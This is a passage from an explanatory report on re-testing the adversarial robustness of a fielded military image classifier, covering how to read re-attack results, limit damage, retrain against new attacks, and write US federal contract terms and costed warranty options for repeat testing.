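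A result of 59.5% would be harder to judge, since the interval would include values above and below the minimum. The simplest rule is to compare the measured figure itself with the minimum. The choice of images could have raised or lowered that figure, but trying more attacks could only have lowered it, so the uncertainty is no reason to pass a model that measures below the minimum.

### Errors that the first check does not catch

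Rerunning the original suite should expose a changed environment. It will not expose every other mistake.

The second team may have less access than the first. If the supplier now refuses to release the parameters, the team can only submit images and read the model's answers. The newer attacks will probably break fewer images, as black-box attacks did in the public CIFAR-10 challenge, and the ministry may conclude that its model has held up well. Without the parameters, the team can add to the list of broken images, but it should not renew a white-box figure.

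A supplier that knows the suite can train its model on those attacks. This is mainly a danger with updated models, but it can also happen before the first delivery. Training on strong attacks is a legitimate defence, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the training attack often misses adversarial examples, the model will not resist stronger attacks. The best protection is a tuned attack that the supplier has never seen. The 2,000 reserve images help if the supplier may have seen the test images. If the model scores 65% on the originals and 55% on the reserves, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points.

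With a randomised model, a change in the number of attempts can look like a decline in robustness. If an altered image fools the model 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. If the first team tried each image once and the second tries it ten times, the robustness figure will fall even if the attacks are the same. The second team should rerun the original suite with the new number of attempts before adding anything to it.

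Too few attempts are also a problem, because they make a randomised defence look stronger than it is. Talluri proposes a standard of at least 50 random draws. Testers build the attack by averaging the gradient over many draws, so that it works against the model's typical behaviour and not just on a single draw.

Finally, if the updated suite breaks none of the 1,300 surviving images, the ministry can be fairly confident that the new attacks would succeed on less than about 0.25% of similar images. This is little evidence about attacks outside the suite. A null result from a capable independent team is still good evidence that the first test was sound, and it justifies a new expiry date. The report should describe the result as "no further failures under suite version 2.0", not as proof that the model is secure, and state how much time people spent on the tuned attack.

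### Limiting the damage after a fall

The ministry now has a classifier in service at 56.0%. It can restrict the model's use the same day, while it considers slower remedies, and the list of 180 broken images may show where to draw the line. Say 800 of the test images show ships and 1,200 show things on land, and at delivery 65% of each group survived:

| Test images | Survived at delivery | Newly broken | Survive now | Robust accuracy |
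|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ships | 520 | 130 | 390 | 48.8% |
| 1,200 land targets | 780 | 50 | 730 | 60.8% |

The ministry could stop using the model on ships and keep it for land targets. It should be cautious about the 60.8%, because the team singled out land targets after seeing the results, and choosing a group this way tends to make its figure look better than it should. The land images in the reserve set would be a fairer test. Opponents may also adapt the attack to land targets.

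Another option is to have a person check the model's output. When an attack makes only small pixel changes, an analyst who looks at the picture will usually see what it shows. But if analysts look only at pictures the model marks as threats, they will never see an oil tanker that it has labelled as a fishing vessel. They also need to check a random sample of the pictures the model labels harmless.

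A second sensor, such as radar, makes the attacker's job harder. If attacks leave the camera model wrong on 44% of targets and the radar model wrong on 40%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 18%. The real figure is probably higher, because an opponent can choose targets on which both models are weak, and an intruder who controls the network may be able to alter both data feeds.

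Against that intruder, better network security may do more than any change to the model. The National Academies committee concluded that Air Force testers cannot test for every cyber breach that could affect an AI model. It called for layered defences, including a zero-trust network, which does not trust a user or device just because it is already inside. These defences would help against someone who edits image files, but not against someone who paints a ship to fool the model.

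### Retraining against new attacks

Many buyers will first ask the supplier to train the model on the new attack. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a situation close to the ministry's, in which an organisation deploys a model that resists known attacks and a research group then publishes an attack that it does not resist. Their method, continual robust training, briefly trains the existing model further each time a new attack appears.

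In one study's main experiment, a CIFAR-10 model trained against attacks that limit the total change to the image scored 69.7% against those attacks but only 2.08% against a new spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Further training on the spatial attack alone raised the 2.08% to 54.5%, but it cut accuracy against the original attack to 45.45% and accuracy without any attack from 91.17% to 80.89%. If a model sorted 10,000 pictures a day with no attacker present, that last drop would mean about 1,000 more mistakes a day.

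The improvement did not last either. After two more rounds, each on a different new attack, accuracy against the spatial attack had fallen to 3.93%, close to its starting level.

Dai and colleagues reduced these losses by adding a penalty to the training loss. A classifier gives each class a raw score before it picks an answer, and the penalty grows with how far an attack can move those scores. They prove an upper limit on the difference in average loss between two attacks, which depends on how far each attack moves the scores. A model whose scores move less should therefore lose less when training turns to a different attack.

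| After training on the spatial attack | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 80.89% | 87.24% |
| Accuracy against the original attack | 45.45% | 62.22% |
| Accuracy against the spatial attack | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy when the attacker can use either | 41.05% | 55.04% |
| Time for the further training | 2.78 hours | 4.24 hours |

Even with the penalty, accuracy against the original attack fell by 7.62 points, from 69.84%. The model in the right-hand column was also trained with the penalty from the start, which roughly doubled its initial training time, from 8.68 to 17.17 hours. A supplier that did not include the penalty in initial training should expect a smaller benefit.

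Training on old attacks as well as the newest one also helped. After four kinds of attack had appeared, a model trained with the penalty on the newest attack alone kept 19.2% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the four. A model also trained on the earlier attacks kept 34.92%, and its training took 26.86 hours in total. Training from scratch on all four took 61.09 hours and gave 37.44%. Training from scratch also did better on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. So further training is a reasonable quick repair, and the supplier could train a replacement from scratch in the meantime.

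Each new attack in this study made a different kind of change to the image, whereas the ministry's new attacks all stay within the 8-step rule. Training on a stronger attack of the same kind might lower the old figure less. The study applies more directly if the ministry widens its threat model, for example to include colour changes. Dai and colleagues ran the spatial and colour attacks for only 20 iterations when they measured the results, so a harder test might give lower figures.

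A buyer could adapt a target that allows a lower level of robustness for a grace period after a new attack appears and requires a higher level afterwards. For instance, a ministry might tolerate 50% robustness for the first 60 days and require 60% after that.

Talluri's 2026 review notes that continual training does not guarantee robustness to kinds of attack outside the training set, and that no academic laboratory has followed such models in service long enough to see how they perform. The retrained classifier is also a new model, so it needs a full acceptance test with the old suite, the new attacks, unattacked images, and a fresh attack tuned to the supplier's changes.

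### Reverting, withdrawing or accepting the risk

Reverting to an earlier version makes sense if an update caused the problem. But if new attacks have lowered the score of a frozen model, they may well work on the earlier version too. The team should run the updated attack suite on the earlier version before anyone reinstalls it, which is possible only if a working copy has been kept.

Withdrawing the classifier does little harm if analysts can sort the pictures by hand in time. Withdrawal is most justified when a wrong answer can lead to an attack on the wrong target before anyone checks it, and when an opponent is known to have the model.

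The ministry can also decide to keep using the model at 56.0%. A named official should sign that decision, which should state both figures, the uses it covers, why 56.0% is enough when the contract required 60%, and when the permission ends. Without an end date, a temporary exception could last for as long as the model is in use.

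## Contract terms for repeated attack testing

Under the standard terms of US federal contracts, the buyer usually pays for the repair when a repeat attack test shows that a fielded classifier has fallen below its required robustness figure. This is because accepting the classifier rules out most later claims against the supplier. A buyer that wants the supplier to share the cost, or just to hand over the files for the next test, has to write this into the contract.

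### The legal effect of acceptance

Clause 52.246-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation is the usual inspection clause for large fixed-price purchases of goods. Paragraph (k) makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or "as otherwise provided in the contract". If an exception applies, paragraph (l) lets the government require the supplier to correct or replace the goods at no extra charge, or to repay a fair part of the price. If the supplier still has not complied 10 days after a warning notice, the government can have someone else do the work and charge the supplier for it.

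The government is rewriting the whole regulation but has so far kept both paragraphs. The overhauled text in the Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025) still dates the clause August 1996. Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* reports that virtually all agencies have adopted interim texts of this kind. The Department of Defense's version, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, adds the defence supplement to the general rules.

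The permanent rules are not yet final. According to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the responsible council published proposals in June and September 2026 and should publish the last set before the end of the year. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* does not list Part 46, which covers inspection and warranties, among the parts proposed in June. The council may renumber every clause, so a contract should cite the inspection clause by its title and date as well as its number.

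Commercial products follow Part 12 of the regulation, which has its own warranty terms. The government must normally rely on the supplier's quality checks until the supplier offers the product for acceptance. A buyer of a commercial language model may therefore be able to run its own attacks only between that offer and acceptance.

### Whether a new attack reveals a latent defect

A latent defect is a fault that existed at acceptance but could not have been found by a reasonable inspection. Any other fault present at acceptance is a patent defect. In Kaminer Construction v. United States (1973), the Court of Claims applied much the same test, asking whether ordinary and reasonable care would have revealed the fault. The government has to prove that the defect was latent. No court or contract appeals board appears to have decided whether weakness to an attack that nobody knew about at delivery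 is a latent defect.

Suppose the ministry bought its second classifier on these terms. The contract required 60% robust accuracy, and the model scored 65.0% at delivery but 56.0% when it was attacked again eighteen months later.

The ministry has a good argument. The model file has not changed, so the weakness was already in its parameters on the day of delivery. The old methods, even when run much harder, still leave the figure at 61.5%, so the model would have passed a more thorough inspection with those methods. Only the newly published attacks take the figure below 60%, and no inspector could have run them at delivery.

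The supplier can answer that the model has no defect. Under the inspection clause, goods fail to conform when they are defective in material or workmanship or do not meet the contract's requirements. If the contract required 60% under version 1.0 of the attack suite, the model met that requirement and still does. The supplier can add that every comparable classifier has such weaknesses, so a buyer who wanted protection against future attacks should have paid for it.

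The success of a latent-defect claim probably depends on how the contract words the requirement. "At least 60% robust accuracy within the stated threat model" describes the model itself, so a later attack can prove that the model never met it. Test staff will prefer "at least 60% under suite version 1.0" because they can check it, but this wording weakens the claim because it describes only a test result.

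A claim can fail because the buyer could have found the defect before acceptance, as with the ministry's first classifier. It scored 60% against a minimum of 55%, but more restarts of the original attacks would have lowered its score to 54%. A reasonable inspection could have included those restarts, so the defect was probably patent and acceptance ended the ministry's claim. This is a problem for buyers because weak first tests seem to cause most of the large falls in robustness figures.

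The exception for fraud might help if a supplier knew of a successful attack and hid it. The contract can make this easier to prove by requiring the supplier to disclose every attack that it knows lowers the robustness figure. In other cases, the buyer should rely on the words "as otherwise provided in the contract" and include express terms for later attacks.

### What current US rules put into the contract

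The two Pentagon test manuals already cover some of the necessary terms. Paragraph 4.1.c of the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual on AI-enabled systems, directs test organisations to work with the program manager on contract terms, which should give testers access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, trained parameters and training methods. Paragraph 3.8.a makes the program manager responsible for ensuring that the test team has access to the datasets, the models and the rights to use them.

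The paragraph on contracts gives the purpose of this access as evaluating the developer's performance results. It does not mention attacks or how long the access must last. A supplier could hand everything over for the acceptance test, take it back the next day and argue that it had complied.

The Department of War goes further in paragraph 4.2.b of its cyber manual. Its list of contract provisions includes access to the contractor's laboratories, help with government tests, and source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software where applicable. It also includes delivery of test copies and of test evidence that repairs work. But the repair duty in paragraph 4.2.b(1)(k) covers only weaknesses that the government finds before acceptance. The manual separately requires program managers to provide resources for repairs and retesting throughout the system's life, so the department may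 have to fund repairs after acceptance without any contractor being obliged to make them.

The Department of Defense also wants test staff to help write requirements. In its 2025 guidebook, which has a section on contracting, the department asks them to check that a requirement is testable in principle and that someone can develop a workable test programme for it. The requirement "The model shall be robust to adversarial attack" would fail this check.

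Two broader instruments are less useful for scheduling repeat tests. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for continued testing and monitoring under AI contracts, but exempts AI used in national security systems, which probably include most of the models at issue here. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the department to bring a security framework for AI into its procurement rules. Protecting a model from theft and tampering would help keep its parameters from an opponent, but would not determine when the next attack test is due.

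### Terms the buyer needs

The contract should contain two separate promises about the robustness figure. The first is that the system will meet a minimum figure at delivery, tested against an attack suite identified by version and date. The second is that the supplier will repair the system if its figure falls below a stated minimum under later versions of the suite within a set period. The supplier can then be sure on delivery day that it has passed, and the buyer still has a claim if new attacks push the figure below the second minimum.

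The second promise is a kind of warranty, and the regulation allows the buyer to include one. A warranty can run for a stated time or depend on "the occurrence of a specified event", which could be a re-attack that the model fails. The contract must state exactly what the supplier warrants, for how long, and what the buyer may demand. If the ministry dictates the model's design, the supplier's duty will usually cover only faulty work and failure to meet the specification. The ministry should therefore specify the performance it needs and leave the design to the supplier.

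#### Re-attacks as priced options

An option gives the buyer the right to order something later at a price fixed now. The ministry can ask every bidder to price options for one scheduled re-attack a year and a limited number of triggered ones. It gets the price while suppliers are still competing and pays only for the tests it orders. The quote should cover the supplier's help, such as a few days of an engineer's time, even if an independent team runs the attacks.

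ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) describes proposed rules that would make such options easier to write. The standard option clauses would cover both supplies and services. The rules would also remove the general five-year limit on contract length, though statutory limits would remain. The parties could agree to delay an option deadline that falls during a lapse in government funding. Without that agreement, the ministry could lose its right to a re-attack because of a budget dispute.

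#### Access for as long as the model is in service

The buyer needs a working copy of the fielded version of the model, its parameters and the surrounding software. The buyer also needs permission to attack them, because a software licence may forbid reverse engineering or publishing test results. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to keep the accepted version running on a test server and to announce changes in advance.

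The test team can attack a model without its training data, but another company would need that data to repair it. The inspection clause lets the government have someone else repair defective goods at the original supplier's expense. That right is of little use for a neural network if the new contractor has neither the training data nor the training code.

A supplier that will not hand these over could deposit them with an independent holder, who would release them if the supplier closed down or missed a repair deadline. The inspection clause requires the supplier to keep its inspection records only for the period set in the contract, so that period should cover the model's whole service life.

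#### A repair duty with a deadline

The ministry could allow 60 days from notice that a model has failed a repeated attack test to delivery of a repaired model. The clause's 10-day period would rarely be enough to retrain and retest the model.

The contract also has to define what counts as a repair, because retraining against one new attack can reduce accuracy elsewhere, as Dai and colleagues found. The repaired model should reach the minimum under the whole current attack suite and lose no more than, say, two points of accuracy on unaltered images.

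When no supplier can meet the minimum any more, the contract should provide for a price reduction, a lower minimum for restricted uses, or an end to the remaining payments. Treating the supplier as in default in that case would mainly produce litigation.

#### Who pays

The inspection clause already divides the cost of testing sensibly. The government pays for most of its own tests, but it can charge the supplier for a retest if it has rejected the goods. Under the regulation's guidance on warranties, the supplier also pays to test repaired items unless the warranty provides otherwise.

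The parties can assign repair costs according to when the attack methods became public. If methods that were public before delivery bring the model below its minimum, the supplier pays, because it could have tried them itself. If only newer methods bring it below the minimum, the two sides share the cost. The re-attack team has to run the old methods first to establish which rule applies. Under these terms, the ministry and the supplier share the cost of repairing the ministry's second classifier.

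The supplier's sole responsibility for weaknesses that old methods can reveal has to end fairly soon. Such a weakness is probably a patent defect, and the regulation does not allow a warranty to extend liability for patent defects beyond a reasonable time after acceptance. Twelve months seems defensible, so the ministry should order its first re-attack within the first year, even if the figure remains valid for longer.

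#### Disputes over whether an attack counts

Before signing, the two sides should agree on what makes a new attack admissible. They can write the test team's own rule for this into the contract.

If the model fails a re-attack, the supplier should receive the altered images and have ten working days to object. It might show that an image was changed more than permitted, that its label is wrong or that the team attacked the wrong version of the model. These objections should be taken seriously, since a bug in the attack code exaggerated the results of the first published re-test of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. An independent laboratory can check each disputed image in a few minutes.

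The number of disputed images also determines whether a dispute could change the result. The re-attack left the ministry's model 80 images short of the minimum, so the supplier would have to overturn 80 of the 180 new failures to pass. If it objects to only 30, the model fails even if every objection succeeds, so the repair can begin while the laboratory reviews those images. The contracting officer still makes the formal decision under US law, and the supplier can appeal, but the laboratory's findings on specific images should leave much less to argue about.

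### The supplier's case against open-ended promises

A supplier can fairly say that it cannot price the risk of attacks nobody has invented yet. To price a risk, an insurer needs to know how often losses occur and how large they are. Nobody has measured how often damaging attacks arise for fielded models, and responding to one could require a week of retraining or a complete redesign.

The supplier also cannot spread the risk as an insurer would. If it sells similar classifiers to twenty customers, one new attack could affect all twenty in the same month. A small company could face twenty repair deadlines with one team of engineers.

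Bidders may respond by adding a large safety margin to the price or by not bidding. Those who still bid low may not have understood the risk, and their warranty is worthless if they go bankrupt. The regulation addresses part of this problem by making warranties optional, requiring their benefits to be in proportion to their cost, and requiring contracting officers to consider what the supplier will charge for the added liability. It also bars most warranties from cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the government pays the supplier's allowable expenses.

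This is a strong argument against unlimited liability for future attacks, though there is little public evidence on how many bidders such a term would drive away. The argument is much weaker for attacks that were public before delivery, because the supplier chose the training method and could have run those attacks. A supplier that bears none of the cost also has less reason to look for failures. Under the regulation, one of the two main purposes of a warranty is to encourage good quality.

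The usual compromises divide the risk in different ways:

| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | Main drawback for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Capped repair hours | Repair work up to a fixed number of hours | The hours may run out before the model passes |
| Shared cost | An agreed share of each repair, up to a ceiling | The buyer has to check what each repair really cost |
| Warranty limited to the suite in force at signature | Repair if the model fails attacks from that suite | New attacks are not covered |
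| Subscription | Updated models at regular intervals | Each update needs its own acceptance test |

A warranty that covers only the test suite in force at signature is nearly worthless for a frozen, deterministic model, because the model will almost certainly pass the same suite again. The warranty becomes useful if it covers the suite's methods at any settings, because a later team can then use stronger settings and show that the first test was too weak.

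Such a warranty can even weaken the ministry's protection. Outside commercial purchases, a contract with an express warranty must also exclude implied ones, such as fitness for a particular purpose. The ministry might therefore trade a broad but uncertain protection for a narrow one that never applies. The regulation still forbids a warranty clause from limiting the government's rights over latent defects under the inspection clause.

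A subscription suits language-model agents because their suppliers release new versions anyway. The proposed federal rules would let agencies buy metered services such as cloud computing at a firm fixed price, which might suit hosted models. But an update can improve a model's ordinary performance without making it harder to attack, so part of the fee should depend on passing a repeat attack test.

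### A costed comparison

All the prices in this example are invented. The ministry wants cover for five years and plans a re-attack at the end of each of the first four years. An independent team charges $100,000 per re-attack. If the model fails, repairing it costs $300,000 and testing the repaired model costs another $100,000.

Under the first offer, the supplier charges $1 million at signature, which covers any repairs for five years and the tests of repaired models. The ministry must also pay for the four re-attacks, because it needs them to know when to claim. Its total is $1.4 million, regardless of how many repairs are needed.

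Under the second offer, the ministry buys four yearly options and pays for repairs as they arise. If damaging attacks appear at a rate of λ a year, the chance that any one yearly test finds the model below its minimum is 1 − e^(−λ). The expected total is then

4 × $100,000 + 4 × (1 − e^(−λ)) × $400,000

At the rate of 0.3 a year assumed earlier for setting test intervals, each test has a 26% chance of failure. The ministry should expect about 1.04 failures in four tests, which would cost $415,000 and bring the total to about $815,000.

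| Assumed rate of damaging attacks | Expected failures in four tests | Yearly options, expected total | Five-year warranty, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 a year | 0.56 | $623,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 0.3 a year | 1.04 | $815,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 0.6 a year | 1.80 | $1,122,000 | $1,400,000 |
| 1 a year | 2.53 | $1,411,000 | $1,400,000 |

The warranty breaks even for the buyer only if damaging attacks appear about once a year, more than three times the assumed rate of 0.3 a year. At the assumed rate, well over half of the supplier's $1 million price pays for uncertainty and profit.

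With the options, the ministry pays $2 million if all four tests fail. The warranty is cheaper if three or more tests fail, which has about a 6% chance at the assumed rate. A ministry that could not afford the extra money might reasonably choose the warranty for its predictable cost, provided the supplier is likely to stay in business for five years.

A contract with capped hours falls in between. Suppose the ministry prepays for 1,500 hours at $200 an hour, enough for one repair. If repairs are needed at the assumed rate, there is a 30% chance that the ministry never needs the hours and a 28% chance that it needs more than one repair.

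If the ministry and the supplier share repair costs, the supplier can estimate its share when it bids. If it pays half the cost of each repair and its test, up to $500,000 over the five years, its expected cost is about $200,000. It will probably add about that much to its bid, so sharing is unlikely to save the ministry money. The advantage is that the supplier has a reason to build a better model, because it loses money whenever the model fails.

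The calculation assumes that every repair works and that failures in different years are unrelated. It also leaves out the cost of running the contract and the damage a weak model might do between tests. A badly tested model would be more likely to fail its first re-attack than the formula suggests. On these figures, yearly options with a capped, shared repair cost look like the best choice for the ministry.

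### A model clause in plain words

The numbers below fit the ministry's second classifier and the invented prices. A contracts lawyer would need to adapt the wording to the applicable law.

1. **Figure at delivery.** The model must classify at least 60% of the agreed test images correctly under attack suite version 1.0, within the threat model in Annex A. The acceptance record will give the suite's date.
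2. **Figure in service.** For five years after acceptance, the model must also reach 60% on the same images under each later version of the suite. Acceptance does not end this duty.
3. **Re-attacks.** The buyer may order one scheduled re-attack a year and up to two more in any year after a trigger listed in Annex B, at the prices in Annex C.
4. **New attacks.** The buyer may add an attack to the suite if it fits the threat model, someone has reproduced it, an opponent could deliver it in service, and it breaks images that survived the earlier suite. This includes attacks that the test team designs for this model.
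5. **Access.** While the model is in service, the supplier will give the buyer's test team the parameters, the surrounding software, a working test copy and permission to attack it. The supplier will deposit the training data and code with an independent holder. It will promptly report any attack it knows of that lowers the figure.
6. **Repair.** The buyer will report a failed re-attack within 30 days. Within 60 days of that report, the supplier will deliver a model that reaches 60% under the current suite and loses no more than two points of accuracy on unaltered images.
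7. **Payment.** The buyer pays for re-attacks. The supplier pays for the repair and its test if, within 12 months of acceptance, methods that were public before delivery bring the model below 60%. In all other cases the two sides pay half each, and the supplier's half-shares will not exceed $500,000 in total.
8. **Failure to repair.** If the supplier misses the deadline, the buyer may reduce the price fairly, or obtain the deposited material and have another company repair the model. The limits in paragraph 7 still apply to the supplier's costs.
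9. **Disputes.** The supplier has ten working days to challenge specific altered images or the admission of an attack. The independent laboratory named in Annex D will report within ten more. The supplier will start the repair in the meantime if the unchallenged images alone put the model below 60%.
10. **Other rights.** Nothing in this clause limits the buyer's rights over latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud.
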